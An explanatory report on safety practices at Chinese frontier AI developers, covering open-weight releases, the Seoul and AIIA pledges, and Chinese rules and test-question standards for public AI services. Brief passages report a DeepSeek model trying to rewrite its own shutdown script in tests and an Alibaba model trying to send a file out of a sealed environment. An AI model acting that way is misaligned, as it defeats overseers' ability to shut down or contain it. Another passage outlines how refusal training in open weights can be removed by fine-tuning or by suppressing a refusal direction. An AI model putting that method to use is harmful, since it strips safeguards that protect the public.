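# Safety practices at Chinese frontier AI developers

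## The companies, their models and what open weights change

Chinese frontier AI developers are the companies that train China's most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. A developer's safety practices are the steps it takes to find out whether a model could cause serious harm and to prevent that harm, along with what it publishes about both. Specialists call the gravest harms "frontier risks": help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, when people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down an AI system.

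American developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google face the same risks, but they keep their strongest models on their own computers. Chinese companies have more often published their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download, run and alter. This difference affects nearly every other part of how they can manage risk. Company practices are also changing fast. The Beijing company Zhipu held back a model's weights for a safety review in August 2026, and DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December. A statement from early 2026 that a company "has no framework" may therefore no longer be true.

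### The developers

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Its R1 model startled investors in January 2025, causing the chip maker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). According to DeepSeek's list of releases, V4-Pro reached general release on 13 August 2026, and the latest version of V4.1-Flash followed on 17 October. Both are open-weight models. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, and its permissive MIT licence allows commercial use (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, 2026).

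The e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba, also based in Hangzhou, develops Qwen, the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models. But it kept the weights closed for its newest flagship, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November 2026, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Smaller versions of the series are to follow, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba did something similar in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, which the research group Epoch AI lists as available only through a programming interface (API).

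Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, was founded in 2019, has close ties to Tsinghua University and is now publicly listed. It has published weights from its GLM line since 2021, according to Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* (2026). Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to run safety checks, and GLM-5.4 has since succeeded that model.

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors, makes the Kimi models. It launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as a hosted service in July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for later that month. In October, Moonshot released an upgrade, Kimi K3.1, and deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as reported in China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

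MiniMax, a listed company in Shanghai, released M4 on 3 December 2026. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters and is so far available only as a hosted service; MiniMax plans to release the weights some weeks after launch, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

Through 2025, ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, sold its strongest models as hosted services and released the weights of smaller ones, such as Seed-OSS in August of that year. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, launched Hunyuan 4 in November 2026 (Сизов, 2026, *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*). The search company Baidu began with closed models and has since released the weights of some of its flagships. StepFun, a Shanghai start-up led by the former Microsoft researcher Jiang Daxin, published the weights of its Step 3 model in 2025.

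### Distance from the American frontier

On 8 December 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The highest-placed Chinese model, MiniMax's M4, scored 47 points on the tester's composite index, 18 fewer than the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same score, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026).

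The gap was 4 points in January. It has widened partly because the measure changed. Artificial Analysis now gives 60% of the weight to non-public questions and 55% to complex agent tasks, which are long jobs that a model carries out with tools. The new mix exposed weaknesses in Chinese models at scientific research and software engineering. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

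Other evaluators measure the gap by how much earlier an American or closed model reached the same level. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. On skills useful for cyberattack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, as Clark reported in *Import AI 465* (2026). Stanford's AI Index put the gap at only 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026), but this is a difference in scores, and a small difference in scores can represent months of work.

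All of these estimates predate the autumn's American releases, so they probably understate the gap in December. They also cover only released models. Interconnects guesses that Zhipu takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have much better models in house. On this account, Chinese developers keep improving their scores while American developers test their models before release. If so, Chinese developers stay near the frontier partly by spending less time on safety work. They also have a commercial reason to move fast. Interconnects thinks Zhipu's benchmark results directly affect its share price, and Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) reports that MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48% when M4 was released.

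Chinese models lag American ones by several months, so American companies usually encounter a dangerous ability first and Chinese developers have some warning of it. The lag is also short enough that an ability American companies keep behind filters can appear in a downloadable model within a year.

### What changes when the weights are public

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model can predict and generate text. They hold most of what the model has learned. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes the Stanford computer scientist James Landay on the common confusion between open-weight and open-source models. An open-source release should also include enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer built the system, while an open-weight release can leave the training data and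 the model's history unclear.

If someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network, the request goes to the developer's computers. There, a classifier, a small program trained to spot dangerous requests, can stop it before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because the developer trained it to. Another filter can check the answer before the user sees it, and the developer can keep a record and close the account. Zhipu described this kind of arrangement for GLM-5.3, with a request classifier and a monitor on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before it answers.

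If the same person downloads the weights, they don't get the classifier, the output filter or the account records, which stay on the developer's computers. Companies that host open models for others can add their own guardrails or leave them out. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that evaluates models, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's guardrails and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This result covers only one behaviour in one test.

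Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but anyone who holds a copy can remove it. Late in training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, which leaves most of its underlying knowledge intact. A user can therefore undo the refusals by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies. A user can also remove them without retraining by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, isolating the pattern that accompanies refusal, and suppressing it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard because the model never acquires the skill. Alibaba partly did this for Qwen4-Max by removing data meant to improve attack skills, although a determined user can try to train such skills back into any model with open weights.

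A developer can shut down a hosted model or cut off a customer, but it cannot recall open weights that others have downloaded. For this reason, AISI has called the misuse risk from increasingly capable open models "persistent and irreversible", The Decoder reports. The developer cannot repair downloaded copies either. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Alibaba model, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed-off environment. Alibaba can correct a fault of that sort in the next version, but existing copies will keep it until their owners replace them.

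With a hosted service, a developer can release a model, watch how people use it and correct mistakes. With open weights, the developer has to do the serious safety work before publication. Open weights also require different tests. A refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, describes the model as released, but a user may remove the refusals within days. A dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether the model could give real help with severe harm, is a better guide to what a modified copy might do. DeepSeek's December policy reflects this difference by requiring separate approvals for online service and for publishing weights.

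Hardware limits who can run a downloaded model. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. That is far beyond a personal computer, so anyone who wants to run it needs expensive hardware or a cloud company willing to rent some. Interconnects expects this barrier to fall because the size of model needed for a given ability keeps shrinking. The newsletter also doubts that a single company's caution achieves much, because once any developer publishes weights with strong hacking skills, the monitoring on everyone else's services "barely matters". This conclusion seems too strong. A delay of even a few weeks gives software makers time to use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers have it, and monitoring still catches people who lack the hardware or skill to run their own copy. But the newsletter's argument is a fair objection to any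 claim that guardrails on a hosted service make an open-weight model safe.

### The case for openness

Open weights give users cheaper models, the freedom to adapt them, and control over their data, which they don't have to send to the developer. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) estimates that users get roughly 90% of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek says open weights also speed up academic research, encourage economic innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves.

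Open weights benefit safety by letting outside evaluators test a model thoroughly without the developer's permission. When UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were released, Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a selection of their cyber tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). AISI planned a fuller comparison after the release.

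Chinese developers also have a commercial motive for publishing weights. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can reach more users than Moonshot's chips could serve. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access.

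The Chinese government has encouraged open-weight releases, but its support may not be unconditional. President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. However, government agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their weights (Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, though approval would be automatic for open-source technology (Brand and Lambert, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, 2026).

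### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the name of China's Cybersecurity Law and in the ordinary phrase for AI safety, and translators choose which English word to use. Official usage also includes political security, so content that the authorities forbid counts as an *anquan* problem, as does a data leak or a model that helps someone make a weapon.

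Chinese and Western officials also share the phrase "human control" of AI, which is similarly ambiguous. Chatham House interprets it as effectively meaning, in China, control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

When a Chinese company reports a "safety test", it may have asked the model a long list of questions about politics, pornography and discrimination and counted the refusals, which is close to what the rules for public launches require. Or it may have hired hackers to attack its servers, or measured whether the model could help a novice grow a pathogen. A model can score perfectly on forbidden political topics when nobody has tested it on pathogens, so a pass means little unless the company says what it tested.

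### The parts of a safety practice

A developer can adopt some safety practices without others. For example, it may test its models carefully but publish nothing, or publish a safety policy that it has yet to apply to any model.

- A promise is a public pledge, often one that many companies sign together.
- A legal duty is something the state requires of a developer, whatever it has promised.
- A written safety framework sets out which severe risks the developer tests for, what results count as too dangerous, and what it then does.
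- A test produces evidence about a particular model. Developers usually publish the results, if at all, in a model card, the document that describes a model's training and abilities.
- A safeguard reduces the harm a model can do, through its training or through guardrails around a hosted service.
- A release decision settles who gets the model, in what form and when. For open weights it is the last point at which the developer has control.
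- An outside check is a test or a grade from people who do not work for the developer.

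## Safety pledges signed by Chinese companies since 2024

Chinese AI companies have signed two main voluntary pledges on the safety of their models. The first was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the second was the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, from a Chinese industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), that December. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to decide in advance how much risk is too much, and to stop if they could not stay below that level. The AIIA's signatories promised to test their models and manage the risks, but set no level at which they would stop. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both.

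### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

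The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out how a company should decide whether to proceed with a model. The company assesses the model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds for severe risks that it would consider intolerable unless safeguards reduced them. It explains how it chose the thresholds, gives examples of situations that would cross them, and defines them clearly enough that someone can tell whether a model has crossed them. It also decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If safeguards cannot reduce the risk that far, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government stressed in its announcement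 that this promise also bound companies from China and the United Arab Emirates.

Each company was to publish its procedure as a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The Seoul commitments contain no clause on open weights, but signatories agreed to consider the context in which they deploy a model. A company that took this seriously would have to judge a hosted service and an open release separately. Suppose its threshold is a model that gives an untrained person real help in growing a dangerous virus, and its newest model reaches that point. The company could offer the model as a hosted service if it added filters and testing showed that they worked. The same model could still be too risky to release openly, because an open release comes without those filters.

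Signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices. They agreed to have experts from inside and outside the company red-team their models, which means attacking them to find out how they fail. They also agreed to encourage outsiders to report flaws and to protect unreleased weights from theft, though this protection matters only until release for companies that publish their weights.

The procedure gives companies a lot of discretion. Each one picks its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, which for Zhipu is the Chinese government. It can withhold details that would increase the risk or reveal too much commercial information, and it can change its approach if it explains the change publicly. Nobody inspects the companies, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments.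 Only publication gives them any force, because it lets outsiders compare a company's releases with its thresholds. If a signatory doesn't publish the framework it promised, outsiders can't check whether it is keeping its other commitments.

### Zhipu's record and the later signatories

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China to the list (MLex, 2025). That brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent are not on the list.

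Sources conflict on whether Zhipu has published a framework. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* stated that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, reported that Zhipu had published a framework and was still implementing it. But by June 2026 the institute found no published framework from Zhipu, and none appears to have come out since.

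The November entry may rest on what Zhipu told the institute, which used companies' survey answers for some other entries. Zhipu may also have an internal document that it counts as a framework. Neither would fulfill its promise to publish a framework. Zhipu most likely missed the February 2025 deadline and, nearly two years later, still hasn't kept the central promise it made at Seoul.

Zhipu's conduct has improved more than its published safety policies. In August 2026, it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. A researcher at Concordia AI said this was, to the researcher's knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Pausing a release to check its risks is the kind of step the Seoul commitments call for. But Zhipu had not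 published thresholds, so outsiders could not know what result would have led it to withhold the weights permanently.

In December 2026, MiniMax said publicly that it had restricted some abilities in the general release of M4 and would offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. This is a real safeguard, but again outsiders cannot measure it against a threshold. In February 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* identified the stock-listing filings of Zhipu and MiniMax as a new source on how the two companies present their safety work.

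Western signatories have fallen short too. AI Frontiers called compliance with the Seoul commitments "patchy" around the world. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks, but the institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs. It rated Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented theirs, based on the companies' own survey answers. Publication is the easiest requirement to check, and outsiders still have to rely on the companies' word for much of the rest.

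### The AIIA commitments of December 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a consortium that works under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under the same ministry, announced the alliance's safety commitments in December 2024. The first 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu and 01.AI. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Most of the others were established technology companies such as Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek, along with China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom. Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first signatories.

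Signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) made six promises:

1. Put a designated leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, define "realistic safety risk baselines", and adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source projects.
2. Have experts test and red-team models before releasing or updating them.
3. Guard training data against poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material, and protect users' data with encryption and access controls.
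4. Test the company's own hardware and software for weaknesses, and prepare a response to security incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about each model's abilities, limits and risks.
6. Study the risks of new applications, such as robots and agents, and share the findings.

Much of this is ordinary information security. The testing commitment is also less specific than the word "red-teaming" suggests. For large models, companies agreed to prioritise testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. An unreliable model can do harm in all of those fields, but a company could test its model in every one of them without checking whether it would help someone make a weapon.

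The two pledges compare as follows.

| | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | AIIA commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | By internal and external testers, for "severe and novel threats" | By experts, before a release or update; priority on reliability in everyday fields |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework; report abilities and limits; share further detail with trusted bodies, including home governments | Disclose safety measures, abilities, limits and risks, for example in model documents or service agreements |
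| Thresholds | Define intolerable levels of severe risk, explain them and give examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition |
| Halting | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | No such promise |
| Deadline | Framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| Enforcement | None | None; signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" |
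| Open models | No specific clause | "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects |

The largest practical difference is that the AIIA commitments have no halting clause. A developer could find that its new model gives real help with a biological weapon, report this in the model card, and publish the weights anyway. It could still argue that it had kept all six AIIA promises, since it tested the model and disclosed the risk. The same release would violate the Seoul commitments if the developer's thresholds covered biological weapons.

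The AIIA commitments deal with open models better than the Seoul commitments, at least in principle. They call for separate measures when companies publish model weights, as Chinese companies often do, whereas the Seoul commitments mention weights only as something to protect from theft. But the AIIA text describes these measures only as "appropriate", which a signatory could take to mean a safety review before every release or a few lines in the licence.

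Singer suggests that economic policy may explain the lack of red lines. The Chinese government wants AI to increase economic growth, and after its crackdown on technology companies in the Covid years, it wanted to show that it was not overregulating the industry.

### The version reissued under CnAISDA

In February 2025, during the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). China presents it as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Its Chinese name uses the word "network", which is more accurate than "association". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it exists mainly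 to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do. In October 2025 it still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers.

CnAISDA released an updated version of the AIIA pledge in July 2025, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the first five promises unchanged from the original. The sixth, which had been about research, now also covers "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" and closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. A seventh commits companies to join international discussions of AI safety and share good practice.

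The revised pledge is stronger on severe risks in one respect: companies now promise to prevent frontier risks as well as study them. But the drafters removed the mentions of agents and robots, the only frontier technologies named in the original. They also did not specify which risks they meant, although Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The revised pledge still has no thresholds and no promise to halt.

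AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. However, Concordia AI found that the pledge's website listed the original 17 signatories, which would include DeepSeek, and five new ones (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE). The website may have carried over the earlier names, and AI Frontiers may have counted only the companies that backed the new version.

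DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. It gave up little by not signing, since signatories faced no inspections or deadlines. In December 2026, it nevertheless published a risk policy of the general kind that Zhipu had promised in Seoul.

### Follow-up, and the pledges of 2026

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how signatories carry out the commitments, and the pledge's website later summarised 43 common practices. Concordia AI judged the summaries fairly generic and found little in them about individual companies.

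There is little other evidence of compliance. A headline in the October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter mentions a new safety department at ByteDance. This is consistent with the AIIA pledge ByteDance signed, which calls for specialist safety teams, but the company may well have had other reasons to set up the department almost two years later. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, drew attention to the 17 companies' commitments, according to China Daily. That gives the pledge some standing abroad but is not evidence that any company has kept it.

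No new company pledge on severe risks appears to have come out of the next World AI Conference, in July 2026, though it would have been an obvious occasion for a stronger one. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), and President Xi gave a keynote. The main institutional result was an agreement between governments, in which 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to help developing countries build up their AI capacity. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes an evening event that CnAISDA held for more than 70 participants on testing methods, safety standards and cooperation.

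Chinese companies signed new pledges on AI agents in 2026. In July the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents handle personal information, with Baidu among the companies involved, as TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported. On 4 November, 20 organisations led by CAICT, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi, launched a broader "self-discipline convention" on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to the summary in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), four of the convention's eight measures are about connecting agents to one another, making them compatible and spreading their use. The others cover trust and verification, cybersecurity, internal management and user protection. The founding companies agreed to let industry associations and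 the public oversee their work on agents. Loss of control is most likely to become a practical problem with agents, because they can act on their own for hours, but the summary mentions no limit on their capabilities.

American companies had signed a new pledge of their own a few weeks earlier. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed an agreement at the White House, according to 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a Chinese state radio report. They promised four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team to run it and fix problems, independent outside evaluators, and an independent board committee to ensure the fixes are made. They also agreed to watch for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and to stop models from breaking into computer systems in ways nobody intended.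 President Trump called the agreement morally binding. It is voluntary, like the Chinese pledges, and contains no penalties. Unlike the AIIA commitments, it names the dangers and gives outside evaluators a role.

### The dispute over convergence

Singer reads the AIIA commitments as a sign that Chinese and Western developers are coming to agree on what safety requires. The AIIA commitments share their main headings and some exact wording with the Seoul commitments, so their drafters probably worked from the Seoul text. Beijing had done something similar in 2023, when it launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led international statement on AI risk. Singer's explanation is that an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if officials can trace it to Chinese roots.

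Singer also thinks the ministry's backing gives the AIIA pledge more weight than a private promise would have, and that voluntary pledges in China can become the basis for binding rules. Working groups at the alliance made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Chinese regulators later built on them in their rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, calls this convergence imagined. Its argument is based on the political sense of the word *anquan*. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China released standards for generative AI that also require "red-teaming". In those standards, red-teaming means testing a model with a large bank of questions, and the first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 AIIA signatories had contributed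 to the standards, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. The China Media Project concludes that the companies probably understood the safety pledge in the same way.

It also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and responded with statements about the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also praised official initiatives. These answers are good evidence that political control shapes the models, but weaker evidence about the pledge, because a company can censor its chatbot and still test whether it helps users with weapons.

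The text of the AIIA commitments does not clearly support either side. Most of it concerns reliability, data protection and network security, and none of it mentions political content, which counts against reading the pledge as censorship under another name. But it also does not require companies to test for weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. A company that ran only the government's question bank could reasonably say that it had red-teamed its model. The China Media Project is therefore right that the pledge guarantees little, even if it overstates what the signatories meant by it.

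Singer's evidence is strongest on the promises that burden companies least. Companies in both countries were ready to appoint safety teams, test their models and write documentation. As Singer acknowledges, the pledges differ on thresholds and halting, the promises that could one day force a company to give up a release. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments in Paris, and two did, but the larger ones did not.

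Chinese officials have moved closer to Western concerns since both pieces appeared. In September 2026 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and might develop faster than people can foresee and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's principles. The committee wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the same agency whose content rules the China Media Project cites, so the official meaning of *anquan* now includes more than censorship. The framework also lists promoting AI innovation as the first priority, and it is state guidance that no company has signed.

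Companies seem to have changed less. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes what they heard at the July conference. Graylin found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules and give loss of control little priority. Several people Graylin spoke to blamed American chip controls, arguing that labs short of computing power are more likely to test less thoroughly. These impressions come from conversations with unnamed people, some of whom would like the controls lifted, and they predate Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's policy.

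Companies in both countries signed pledges that nobody enforces, and Western companies have a patchy record of keeping theirs, so it is hard to call the Chinese pledges uniquely hollow. Outsiders can at least tell when a company breaks the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, for example, promised to publish a framework by a certain date and has not done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only the AIIA commitments and never gave a date or threshold that outsiders could check.

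## What Chinese rules require before a model is offered to the public

A Chinese developer can be made to stop offering a public AI service if it breaks the government's rules, whereas breaking a voluntary pledge carries no penalty. The main binding text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and mostly concern the content that a model produces for its users.

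### From a trained model to a public service

The measures apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. If the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. This covers services that could sway what large numbers of people think or bring them together to act, and a general-purpose chatbot that anyone can use would be hard to exclude.

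For the assessment, the start-up checks its training data, tests the model and documents its safeguards. Its filing must include its list of sensitive keywords and its test questions, according to issue 21 of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The measures do not explicitly require the regulator to approve the model, but in practice filing works much like a licence, because companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration to accept their filing before they launch. Officials can also inspect the service, and the company must then explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works.

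Once the chatbot is running, the company must stop any illegal content it produces, retrain the model to correct the fault and report it to the authorities. If a customer uses the chatbot for something illegal, the company must warn, restrict or cut off that customer, keep the records and report the case. All of these duties are written for a company that hosts the model itself.

The start-up must also label what its model generates. The 2023 measures refer to earlier rules on deepfakes, which cover images and video. Separate rules in force since September 2025 also cover text and audio, and require both a notice that users can see or hear and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration proposed labels for virtual avatars, according to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. Labels help people recognise machine-made material,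 which is useful against fraud and large-scale manipulation, but they do not affect what else the model can do.

The measures set no fines of their own. Regulators punish violations under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If these laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn the company, criticise it publicly or give it a deadline to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to fix the problem or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies block it.

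A company may also have to pay damages if its model harms someone. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous the software is, the higher the duty of care on developers and providers compared with that on users. This could give companies a financial reason to test their agents carefully, but that will depend largely on what judges accept as adequate care.

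### The risks and question banks in the national standard

The measures do not specify how a company should assess its model. Those details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it. The standard is formally advisory, as the "T" in its number indicates, but AI Safety in China calls it a de facto requirement because companies have to submit the kind of material it specifies when they file.

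The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. It also sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
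| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the company examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which means anything in the first four groups, the company may not use the source. It samples again after collection and then filters all the data. To check the filtering, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean. A company could use the same procedure to remove detailed material on pathogens or hacking, but the 31 risks give it no specific reason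 to do so.

The company then builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The largest has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, drawn from the first two groups of risks. The third has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, "heroic martyrs", gender and health. Without this third bank, a model could pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

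The company also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, to help it filter text. But the pass rate for the main question bank applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company can't use an output filter to get a model that gives bad answers through the test. In this respect, the standard is stricter than a test of the finished chatbot would be.

### A worked example

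The start-up draws 1,000 questions from its main bank and has people grade the model's answers. The graders find one of the 31 risks in 62 answers, so 93.8% are acceptable. The standard requires at least 90%. The company also runs a technical check on 1,000 questions, using keywords and a classifier. This check finds problems in 71 answers, so the model passes again with 92.9%.

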